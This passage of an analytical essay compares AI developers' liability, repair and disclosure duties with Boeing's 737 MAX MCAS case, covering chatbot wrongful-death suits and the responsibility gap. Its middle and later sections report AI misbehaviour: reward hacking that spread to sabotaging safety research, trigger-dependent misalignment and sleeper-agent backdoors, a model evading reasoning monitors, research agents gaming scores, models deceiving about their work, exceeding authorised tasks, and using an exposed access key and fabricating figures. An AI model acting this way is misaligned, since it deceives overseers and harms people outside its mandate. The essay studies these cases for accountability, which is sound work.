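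A manufacturer that defends itself by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable must show that this was true when the product reached the market and for as long as the product stayed under its control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers usually keeps that control, so complaints that arrive a week before an injury could defeat the defense.

Member states may also remove the defense, within limits, as Finland and Luxembourg had done under the 1985 law. Makers cannot use the separate defense that a fault arose only after release if the software remains under their control.

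The directive does not settle whether a developer must have been unable to discover the general risk or only the particular flaw. Everybody in the field knows that training produces unspecified behavior, but nobody may have been able to find a particular instance. A German case under the old law suggests an answer. A mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child, and the manufacturer argued that no technique could have detected the flaw in that bottle. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court rejected the defense because the industry knew that bottles could explode. If courts treat models the same way, the defense will rarely succeed. A developer would answer that an exploding bottle is a single, well-understood danger, whereas "unspecified behavior" could mean almost anything. That seems to me a fair distinction for a court to consider.

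Chatbots raise another difficulty because the directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that wrong advice in a newspaper does not make the newspaper a defective product. Developers will probably cite this ruling. Plaintiffs can reply that a chatbot generates its advice itself, while a newspaper prints advice that somebody wrote.

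### What the chatbot plaintiffs allege

The first of the major US cases came from Florida, where Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. Garcia alleged that the company had deliberately made its characters seem human and had failed to protect children from them. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected, at that stage, the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (the ruling is summarized in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will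 rule on what the company knew.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had killed himself that spring after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. The claims listed in the caption of their *First Amended Complaint* cover most of the scale below fraud. They include defective design and failure to warn, both under strict liability and negligence, as well as unfair competition and wrongful death.

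The amended complaint makes the alleged knowledge much more specific. Dupré reports in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* that the family now claims OpenAI twice relaxed ChatGPT's restrictions on discussing self-harm. The family's side expects to prove that OpenAI chose to do this knowing that people would die. In its answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT.

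Other plaintiffs also attribute a model's behavior to its maker's choices. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued over a plan that GPT-4o had allegedly drawn up to take her off her medication in about 25 days. They also allege that the model told her to hide the reduction from her doctor. OpenAI probably didn't write such an instruction, and the parents don't say it did. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they rely on the *Model Spec*, which makes the ban on reproducing copyrighted text a firm rule but gives less authority to the guidance on medical advice. On their theory, OpenAI knew how to build a hard limit and chose to build one for copyright instead of medical advice. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and noted that it has since discontinued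 the model.

One weakness of this argument is that GPT-4o flattered users even though the *Model Spec* discouraged flattery, so a firmer sentence about medicine might not have changed its answers. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI tested too little. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, argues that one death was a foreseeable consequence of releasing inadequately tested products, not an anomaly. This negligence argument can succeed even if a jury accepts OpenAI's claim that nobody at the company had recognized the behavior.

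Plaintiffs still have good reason to allege that the company made a deliberate choice. Proof that it knowingly accepted deaths can lead to punitive damages, and it means plaintiffs don't have to argue about what the company could have known.

The cases are still at an early stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve of them, including the Raines', and stayed them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination involved a death, and others concern delusions and psychological decline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to halt a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself, but he decided only that the federal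 and state cases could run side by side, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Tech Justice Law announced three more suits on October 16.

### Can anyone be to blame?

A court can make a company pay without deciding that anyone behaved badly. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for learning machines the answer may be no. People are responsible for what they control, and control requires knowing enough about what a thing will do to be able to act differently. The programmer of an ordinary machine has this control. But as engineers move from written rules to neural networks and learning by trial and error, the machine's behavior depends more on its experience, until they can't predict it even in principle. Blaming them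 would then be unjust, and the machine can't take the blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

Holly Smith's essay *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) offers a way to close part of that gap. She imagines a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. A recent issue of his medical journal had described the danger, but he hadn't read it. He does not know that he is harming the baby, but his ignorance comes from an earlier failure, which Smith calls the "benighting act". People can commit such an act by not investigating, by preventing themselves from finding out later, or by failing to draw a conclusion from evidence they already have.

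OpenAI's omission of a sycophancy test before the April 2025 release looks like a failure to investigate. Its handling of the warnings before the Hugging Face attack looks more like a failure to draw a conclusion. Smith found it harder to say whether the doctor deserves blame for the injury in addition to blame for not reading the journal. If the doctor doesn't, two developers who skip the same test are equally to blame, even if only one has a user who dies.

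In a broader reply to Matthias, the relevant choice is to release the model. Developers know that training produces behavior nobody specified, and that some of it will appear only in use. A company that releases a model anyway has knowingly accepted this, so it can't claim to be surprised by the result.

But this seems to make every unforeseen harm blameworthy. Any city that opens a swimming pool knows that somebody may drown there. If that knowledge were enough for blame, the city would be to blame for every drowning, including one that attentive lifeguards could not prevent. Drug companies, carmakers and hospitals would be in the same position, and blame would no longer distinguish a careful company from a reckless one.

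The objection defeats the reply as stated, but a narrower version of the reply survives. We blame the city if it opened the pool without lifeguards, because drowning is an obvious risk and lifeguards are the obvious way to reduce it. A developer likewise deserves blame for releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable given the precautions it could have taken. That depends on how much the developer tested for predictable kinds of harm, whether it monitored the model in use, and whether it could withdraw the model quickly. Consent also matters, because users of a version labeled experimental have accepted more risk than a teenager who opens a homework helper.

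"Predictable kinds of harm" should be defined neither too broadly nor too narrowly. "Something will go wrong" includes every harm, while nobody could have foreseen that GPT-4o would tell Bowen Wan to hide her dose from her doctor. Negligence law generally asks whether a careful person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact chain of events. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can plainly foresee bad advice to sick or suicidal people. It can't foresee that a model will turn hostile when somebody mentions the maritime industry, unless it knows that the training data contained poisoned fish recipes.

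Matthias is therefore right about a smaller set of cases than he supposed. A developer might test sensibly, monitor closely, react within hours and still cause a death through behavior that nobody could have anticipated. I don't think it would deserve blame, but it could still owe compensation because, as the *Beshada* court reasoned, the company, unlike the family, can spread the cost over all its customers.

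### One harmful answer under five states of knowledge

Suppose a chatbot, late in long conversations, approves users' plans to stop taking blood thinners without seeing a doctor. One user follows its advice and has a stroke. The law would treat the developer differently depending on what the developer knew. This section must split the single row for undetected behavior in the earlier table of states, because a fault the developer avoided finding differs from one nobody could have found.

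"Yes" means the developer's state of knowledge does not defeat the claim. The user would still have to prove the other elements, such as that the advice caused the stroke. The middle columns follow California law.

| What the developer knew | Fraud | Negligence | Failure to warn | Defective design | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It specified the behavior and told the public the opposite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
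| Testers found the behavior, and the company kept quiet | Only if its silence made other statements misleading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff thought the behavior probable and avoided testing for it | Possible, through willful blindness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody knew, but a standard test would have found it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody could have discovered it | No | No | No | Possible | Only if the development-risk defense fails or the country has abolished it |

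Whether a developer was dishonest or merely careless makes a large difference only in a fraud claim. Even the tester's report in the second row may not be enough to prove fraud, because silence is generally fraud only when someone has a duty to speak or has told a half-truth. But if the company's website promises that the chatbot always sends medical questions to a doctor, the company is lying once it has the report and knows the promise is false.

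The first four rows have the same result for the two product claims under strict liability. The developer's knowledge still matters in practice, because the first three rows could lead to punitive damages and a company with an incriminating report in its files is much more likely to settle.

Most of the disputes will concern the last two rows, and the line between them will shift over time. In 2024 a developer could perhaps have claimed that nobody tested conversations of several hundred messages, but it could hardly do so after the lawsuits over GPT-4o. A fault falls between the two rows if an expensive academic study could have found it but an ordinary careful developer would have missed it. A negligence claim over such a fault fails, but a strict failure-to-warn claim survives.

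MCAS belongs in more than one row. The deception about its speed range belongs in the first, and the danger of a single false sensor reading belongs at least in the fourth, because a standard analysis would have exposed it. For an AI developer in the fifth row, the outcome may depend on the state or country where the user had the stroke and on whether the developer has records of what it tested before that day.

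## Repairing a specified function and repairing a trained behavior

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash, and lifted the order on November 18, 2020 (FAA, 2020). Levin (2020) noted in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* that it was the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. In those 20 months Boeing replaced the software that contained MCAS, and regulators had to decide whether the new version was safe. They could judge this because investigators knew what had gone wrong and each change addressed a known failure. A developer can change a trained model within hours, but it may not know what caused an unwanted behavior or where else that behavior occurs, so it can't easily tell whether the repair worked.

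### The new MCAS

Originally, a false high angle-of-attack reading from one sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. A review by the FAA (2020) lists three separate MCAS problems behind this danger, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) ordered a change for each.

| Known failure | Required change | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS acted on a single sensor | MCAS compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it shuts off for the rest of the flight and a light tells the pilots. | Feed the software two conflicting readings and check that MCAS stays off. |
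| MCAS reset itself and pushed again | MCAS activates once each time the angle becomes too steep. It can act again only after the angle has dropped well below the threshold. | Hold the reading high and count the activations. |
| MCAS could move the stabilizer too far | The software limits the movement, so that pilots can always control the nose with the control column alone. | Trigger MCAS falsely and check that a pilot can still fly the aircraft. |

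The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was off by 21 degrees, nearly four times the new threshold. The new software also has the flight-control computers check each other and stop faulty commands to the stabilizer.

Operators also had to install new display software because of an ordinary programming mistake. Boeing had meant every MAX to show an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when the two sensors gave different readings, as earlier 737s did. But its software tied the alert to an optional gauge, so it worked only on aircraft with the gauge. Nobody noticed until the MAX was in service. The MAX therefore also had a behavior that nobody had specified, and engineers could recognize it as a fault because they knew what the alert was supposed to do.

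The FAA also rewrote the pilots' checklists. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union watched airline pilots with different levels of experience use the new procedures, and the FAA then refined a checklist that had caused difficulty. The regulators concluded that MAX pilots needed training in a full-flight simulator, an expense that Boeing had deceived the FAA to avoid.

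Before a MAX could carry passengers again, its operator had to separate certain wires, test the sensors and make a readiness flight. FAA staff also planned to review in person every MAX built during the grounding, according to an FAA timeline (2020).

### Why regulators could check it

US rules require an airliner to be able to keep flying and land safely after any single failure, and after any combination of failures that the maker has not shown to be extremely improbable. Engineers can turn this requirement into a list of failures and test each one. For MCAS, the FAA considered a bird breaking a sensor's vane, a reading that swung back and forth, and two sensors that disagreed by slightly less than 5.5 degrees.

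The British pilots' union and families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, among others, asked for a third source of angle readings. They argued that with only two, the software can't tell which one is wrong. The FAA answered that it doesn't need to, because the software can turn MCAS off if the sensors disagree, and the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS.

The new MCAS still has one fault. If a sensor's circuit fails in a way the computers detect, MCAS keeps working on the other sensor for the rest of that flight, and a bird strike on that sensor could then make MCAS activate falsely. The FAA considers this combination extremely improbable, but its engineers and pilots tested it and found that the crew could control the single activation that would follow. The FAA could describe the remaining fault and measure its consequences.

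Outsiders can use a written requirement to find a mistake, but only if someone gives them access and listens to them. The original MCAS had written requirements too, and the FAA still approved it. The 2020 review involved more people who had no stake in that first approval. A technical board included specialists from NASA, the US Air Force and a federal transport research center, along with FAA staff who had not worked on the original certification. The FAA also answered about 230 public submissions.

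### Ways to repair a trained behavior

A developer has six main repairs available.

| Repair | What it changes | What it leaves in place | How anyone would know it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | The model that users get | The earlier model's faults, and whatever caused the new one | The earlier model's record with users |
| Add an instruction | The text the model reads before it answers | The weights, and with them the habit | Tests with the instruction in place, including attempts to get around it |
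| Filter the output | Which answers reach users | The model, which still writes the bad answers | Counts of bad answers missed and good ones blocked |
| Remove a reward signal or data | Future training | Models that the developer has already trained | Training a new model and looking for the behavior |
| Retrain the model | The weights | Possibly the same behavior, in situations nobody tested | Tests that include those situations |
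| Withhold the model | Who can use it | The behavior, and any danger inside the company | The public is safe from it at once, but only internal monitoring would show whether the developer is |

Returning to an earlier model is the easiest repair to trust because people have already used that model. But OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o well before the April 2025 update, so restoring the previous version removed the increase in flattery but probably left some behind.

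An instruction affects a model's behavior only where a developer includes it. Users who ran OpenAI's coding tool without the ban on goblins could see the behavior it had suppressed. A business that used the same model in its own product would need its own ban.

The developer can at least measure what a filter catches. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10,000, and a filter catches 90% of these but also blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000. In 100 million conversations, the filter stops 9,000 dangerous ones, misses 1,000 and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. If the developer makes the filter less strict to block fewer harmless conversations, it will miss more dangerous ones.

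The measurements also go out of date. OpenAI monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does inside the company, including its written reasoning. But according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the later GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI would have to measure the same monitor again for each new model.

Removing a reward signal or a batch of data addresses the cause of a trained behavior, but confirming the fix requires training a new model, which can take months, and the developer will probably have changed many other things by then.

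### Cheating that turned into sabotage

Anthropic researchers ran one of the most realistic tests of these repairs. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues described training models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in a setup modeled on the company's production training. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the tasks' automatic checks and pass them without solving the problems. Although the training rewarded nothing worse than this cheating, the models also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals, according to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026).

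Anthropic's researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards the answers that people prefer in conversations. The misbehavior disappeared in tests that resembled a chat, so a developer that ran only those tests would have concluded that the repair had worked. In tests where the model worked as an agent, up to 70% of the misbehavior remained, as Dubiński and colleagues report. They think training on bad examples both shifts the model's behavior in general and ties bad behavior to particular situations. Safety training may undo the general shift but leave the bad behavior in situations that the training never covered.

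The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which reduced the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%. During training, the researchers add an instruction telling the model that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The instruction is absent when people later use the model. A plausible explanation is that the model has read a great deal of text in which people who cheat are also bad in other ways, so rewarding it for cheating may make it more like such a person in general. If the instructions permit the cheating, the model can cheat without becoming worse in other ways. Anthropic says it has started using the technique to train Claude.

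Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating. A developer that wants honest code still has to fix the checks, and Jose and Stastny found that fixing them also prevented the wider misbehavior. They gave the open model Llama 3.3 a set of 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran, or by writing code that returned the expected answers. Models that learned these tricks became more misaligned on a set of standard evaluations, while models trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes did not. Inoculated models cheated, but scored about the same on those evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat.

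In a replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested, so the technique seems to depend on details that nobody fully understands yet.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea before reinforcement learning. They wrote about 56,000 documents presenting this kind of cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests, and trained the model on them. Afterward, the model's answers endorsed the cheating, even when challenged, so by these measures the repair had succeeded. But after reinforcement learning on the faulty tasks, these models were more misaligned than models with no protection. Separate runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, where higher is worse, against 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

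An engineer can read the code to check whether the new MCAS compares both sensors. Asking a model whether it now holds the right view shows only how it answers that question. In this experiment, the model's answers did not indicate how it would respond to more training.

### Instructions that bring the behavior back

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can also leave a behavior that certain wording still triggers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, and about 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. When training included an inoculating instruction to adopt an unexpected character in role-play, most of the models almost never did so.

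When given that instruction again, the models nearly always answered "Hitler" when asked their name. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the Hitler persona back at substantial rates. The overlap in wording seems to have mattered more than the meaning. This is a problem for developers who want to suppress a behavior with a firm instruction in the system prompt, because they have to mention the behavior to forbid it.

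In a related experiment, the researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code, then gave it a prompt almost identical to the one xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The model's misalignment rate was especially high. The same prompt did not produce misalignment in ordinary GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code. This supports the view that both the prompt and the training contributed to Grok's behavior, though it doesn't show how xAI trained Grok.

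Differences in setup may explain why these results seem to contradict Anthropic's. Dubiński's team mostly trained models on answers from other sources, while in Anthropic's reinforcement learning the model learned from its own answers and wrote out its reasoning. When the team moved closer to those conditions, the problem shrank. With the exact training instruction restored, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning as well as answers cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Inoculation probably helps in production, but a developer can't assume it has removed all the misalignment.

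In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger appeared, and the behavior survived several kinds of safety training. The newer work on conditional misalignment makes this result more relevant to ordinary products, whose developers don't plant triggers, because the fishing trips and coding templates became triggers without anyone intending it. The newer work is also more encouraging, since inoculation and better checks can prevent much of the damage if the developer applies them during training.

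### Automated researchers

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that AI agents can find such repairs themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception, social bias and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and read each other's results before trying again. They could continue for up to 48 hours.

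The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered, and they scored the method by the geometric mean of these fractions. Because the geometric mean multiplies the numbers together, a method that covered 80% of the distance on one test and none on another would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept another test of each fault hidden from the agents.

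For all ten faults, the best method improved the model on the hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers compared the methods with ideas from 28 people who had each worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written about one of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults that people had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and partly reflects luck.

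A repair can also reduce a fault without removing it. In the sycophancy runs that the researchers used to study their setup, the complete system closed only about 23% to 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and with only 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the model that Anthropic released. The score covers just the ten faults. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning, which is an important gap given Jose and Stastny's experience.

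The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The most common form of cheating was resubmitting the same method to get a better score through random variation. None of the methods the researchers reported as best involved cheating, but a developer relying on automated repairs would need a person or an automated system to keep checking for it.

In this system the tests serve the same purpose as the written requirements did for the new MCAS. They define what counts as fixed, so the agents can work toward it and outsiders can verify the result. But somebody has to write the tests first. The researchers list unknown and rare faults as the first way their approach could fail, because without a test the agents have nothing to improve. Before April 2025, the agents could have helped OpenAI with sycophancy only if someone there had thought to measure it.

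### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorized without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

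Along with its faults, the new model was less prone to "model laziness", meaning that it gave up on tasks less often. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain finds this balance hard to strike, because an agent that pushes through obstacles may also push through limits. This makes the repair harder to specify than the MCAS repair, since engineers could set MCAS to stop at 5.5 degrees of disagreement but nobody can give a number for how persistent an agent should be.

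OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and is keeping the underlying model for more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Withholding the model kept it from the public but did not repair it, and the Hugging Face attack had already shown that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted by thezvi, the model was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra in most tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That looks like a milder form of one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1.

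OpenAI set the standard GPT-6.1 had to meet and judged whether the model met it, whereas Boeing could not decide when the MAX would fly again. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside verification of their safety. Such an order would bring AI developers closer to Boeing's position.

### Hidden repairs and useless warnings

Suppose the home insurer from the earlier example learns that its assistant quotes an outdated flood limit in long chats. Retraining would take weeks, so an engineer adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to avoid discussing flood limits. The assistant stops quoting the wrong figure, but customers who ask about flooding now get a vague answer and don't know why, and some may buy too little cover as a result. The insurer has replaced an unintended fault with a concealed design choice, because customers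 can't see the instruction.

MCAS began as a repair of this kind, since Boeing used it to correct the MAX's handling instead of changing the airframe. The correction was legitimate, and the FAA still accepts it. The danger came from hiding MCAS from the pilots, who had to deal with it when it failed.

The insurer could also leave the fault alone and warn people. A notice that the assistant may quote an old flood limit, and that customers should check page 4 of their policy, gives them a way to catch the error. The insurer's assistant also gave less detailed answers to people who wrote in broken English. A warning about that would be accurate but help almost nobody, because these customers can't easily write differently and never see the better answers that others receive. Similarly, a warning that a chatbot may agree too readily is least useful to someone with a delusion, because the chatbot's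 agreement will feel like confirmation.

Pilots of the 737 MAX received a warning that they could act on only with great difficulty. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told them that a faulty MCAS could look like a runaway stabilizer, according to the aviation magazine Flying. The FAA's first directive, in November 2018, required airlines to add the runaway stabilizer procedure to the flight manual but did not require any change to MCAS. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed four months later. In 2020 the FAA acknowledged that repeated nose-down trim, combined with several other simultaneous cockpit effects, could affect a crew's ability to keep flying safely. The new software no longer depended on pilots recognizing the problem in time.

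### Is AI easier to repair?

An AI developer could argue that the comparison with Boeing makes its position look worse than it is. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and all ChatGPT users got the old model back without doing anything. Returning the MAX to service took 20 months, and mechanics had to work on each aircraft separately.

But these two periods measure different things. Returning to the old GPT-4o ended the public's exposure to the new one, as grounding the MAX did for passengers. The FAA ordered that grounding three days after the second crash. Most of the 20 months went into changing the aircraft and showing that the changes were safe. The corresponding work for GPT-4o would be to train a model with the improvements OpenAI had wanted and show that it doesn't flatter people in any of the ways they actually use it, which can't be done in a weekend.

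The developer has advantages over Boeing. It can run a million tests on a model overnight, and every user gets the same weights that were tested. Boeing's repairs could go wrong on an individual aircraft, so each MAX needed its own flight before returning to service. Fast updates also make it easier to try a repair and withdraw it. But they make it just as easy to release a bad repair, and a developer that expects to fix problems later has less reason to test now.

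None of this applies to a model whose weights the developer has published. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its planned open model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, partly because nobody can retract weights after release, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. The developer can publish a better version, but people keep the copies they have, and anyone running a copy can leave out the developer's instructions and filters. When the FAA approved the new MCAS, it barred foreign 737 MAXs from US airspace unless their owners had made the required changes, but there is no comparable way to stop people from using an old copy of a model.

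## What can be disclosed, to whom and when

In 2016 the FAA could agree to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Congress removed that option in December 2020 with section 105 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in response to the crashes. The section became part of the statute on aircraft certificates, which Congress amended again in 2024, according to the history note in Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447*.

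A manufacturer that holds or wants a certificate for a large airliner must now give the FAA five kinds of "safety critical information".

| The manufacturer must submit | What this would have covered in 2016 |
|---|---|
| The design, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical flight control or changes the flight path or airspeed | MCAS itself |
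| The same for the autopilot and autothrottle, and how they show the crew which mode is active | Nothing, since MCAS worked only with the autopilot off |
| Any failure or condition that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic | A false sensor reading, if Boeing had accepted its test pilot's judgment |
| Any handling fault that meets the regulations only with the help of added software | The handling problem that MCAS corrected |
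| Safety assessments of these systems | The analysis of what happens when the single sensor fails |

The FAA must also ensure that the manuals describe every system that acts without the crew's command and what pilots should do if it fails or behaves abnormally. The manufacturer must report anything it discovers later that would materially change its submission. A knowing violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, far less than the $243.6 million Boeing saved on simulator training.

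These duties apply even where the FAA has delegated certification work to the manufacturer. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that Boeing employees acting as the FAA's representatives did much of the safety analysis that the FAA nominally oversaw. They see the same arrangement in AI, where developers define, run and enforce their own evaluations.

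Section 105 assumes that a manufacturer can list its aircraft's systems, what each one is for and how each might fail. An AI developer could do this for part of its product. Someone deliberately added every system prompt, filter, model switch and tool an agent can use, so a similar rule for AI could easily have covered Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Nobody can make such a list for the weights, because a model's intended function is to answer whatever people type, and its failure modes include most of the ways an answer can be bad. Even in aviation, the duty to report severe failures covers only those the manufacturer anticipates or has identified.

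### Four kinds of information

An AI developer can still tell people what it specified, what it measured, what it did not test and what it learned after release.

A developer can disclose the rules it set for the model and its system prompts, which some developers already publish. It can also disclose its measurements, but these are useful only with their conditions. "The model flatters users 5% of the time" means little unless the reader knows which test produced the figure, how many conversations the developer ran and what they were like. The developer can list what it did not test, including situations it skipped to save time and situations it could not reproduce. Anything it learned after release needs a date, so that readers can tell how long the developer has known.

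The table shows what entries for MCAS and a sycophantic chatbot might look like. The MCAS entry uses facts that investigators established after the crashes. The chatbot figures are invented.

| | MCAS | A chatbot's tendency to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | With flaps up, autopilot off and one angle-of-attack sensor reading high, MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees. It can act again five seconds after the pilot stops trimming. Two cutout switches stop it. | The model should correct users' mistakes politely and should not flatter them. |
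| Measured | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. | In 1,000 English conversations of 10 messages, a tester insisted on a false medical belief. The model gave in 80 times, or 8% (95% range: about 6% to 10%). |
| Not tested | A false sensor reading together with all the cockpit alerts it sets off | Longer conversations, other languages, users with delusions, and chats in which the model remembers earlier ones |
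| Learned after release | October 2018: one faulty sensor activated MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed. | Three weeks after release, users reported more agreement in long chats. The same test with 100 messages gave 20%. |

The MCAS entry describes what the aircraft will do, when it will do it, and which switches stop it, so a crew that felt the nose drop could recognize what was happening and use the switches. An FAA reviewer could read the first row and ask what happens if the single sensor gives a wrong reading.

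A chatbot user can do much less with the other entry. A reply that wrongly agrees with the user looks just like one that rightly agrees, so knowing the rate doesn't help them spot a bad answer. The user can check medical advice elsewhere, but that would be sensible even if the rate were 2%.

The chatbot entry is more useful to people who choose or study models. A hospital could compare the 8% with a competitor's 3%, if both developers ran the same test. A business could end conversations after 10 messages until the developer had tested longer ones. A researcher could run the test on the long conversations the developer skipped, and might find the 20% before users did.

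Only the row on what the developer did not test helps with faults nobody has found. Without it, a reader who sees no mention of long conversations may assume they were tested and had no faults. Even if no faults appeared in 1,000 tests, the fault rate could still be about 0.3%.

### What developers leave out

Developers seldom supply all four kinds of information. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues score large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell to 40 from 58 a year earlier, though part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

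System cards also tend to describe a model rather than the product built on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 agents. Only four had their own system card, and developers had published no internal safety results for 25.

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unwanted behavior along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for disclosing such cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it had often waited to combine several incidents or include them in a new model's system card.

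Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI found three of the incidents on May 25, 114 days before it published, another on July 9, and one more on August 9. In one of the May incidents, a model answering a routine question about a county's earnings figures found somebody's exposed access key, used it without permission, still failed to get the figures, and made them up. In the August incident, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries that it was supposed to use to continue its work.

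OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often such behavior occurs, so the figure of 27 has no total to compare it with. Readers learn what the company learned, but not the rate they would need to judge whether it matters. The goblin statistics would likewise have meant little without the share of conversations they came from.

OpenAI has also decided against disclosing some incidents. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew but did not disclose it, according to a Reuters report summarized in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. That is a defensible reason not to raise an alarm, but the wiki's owner might have disagreed.

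OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag an incident, and technical staff decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company, have no deadline.

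### The duty to warn after sale

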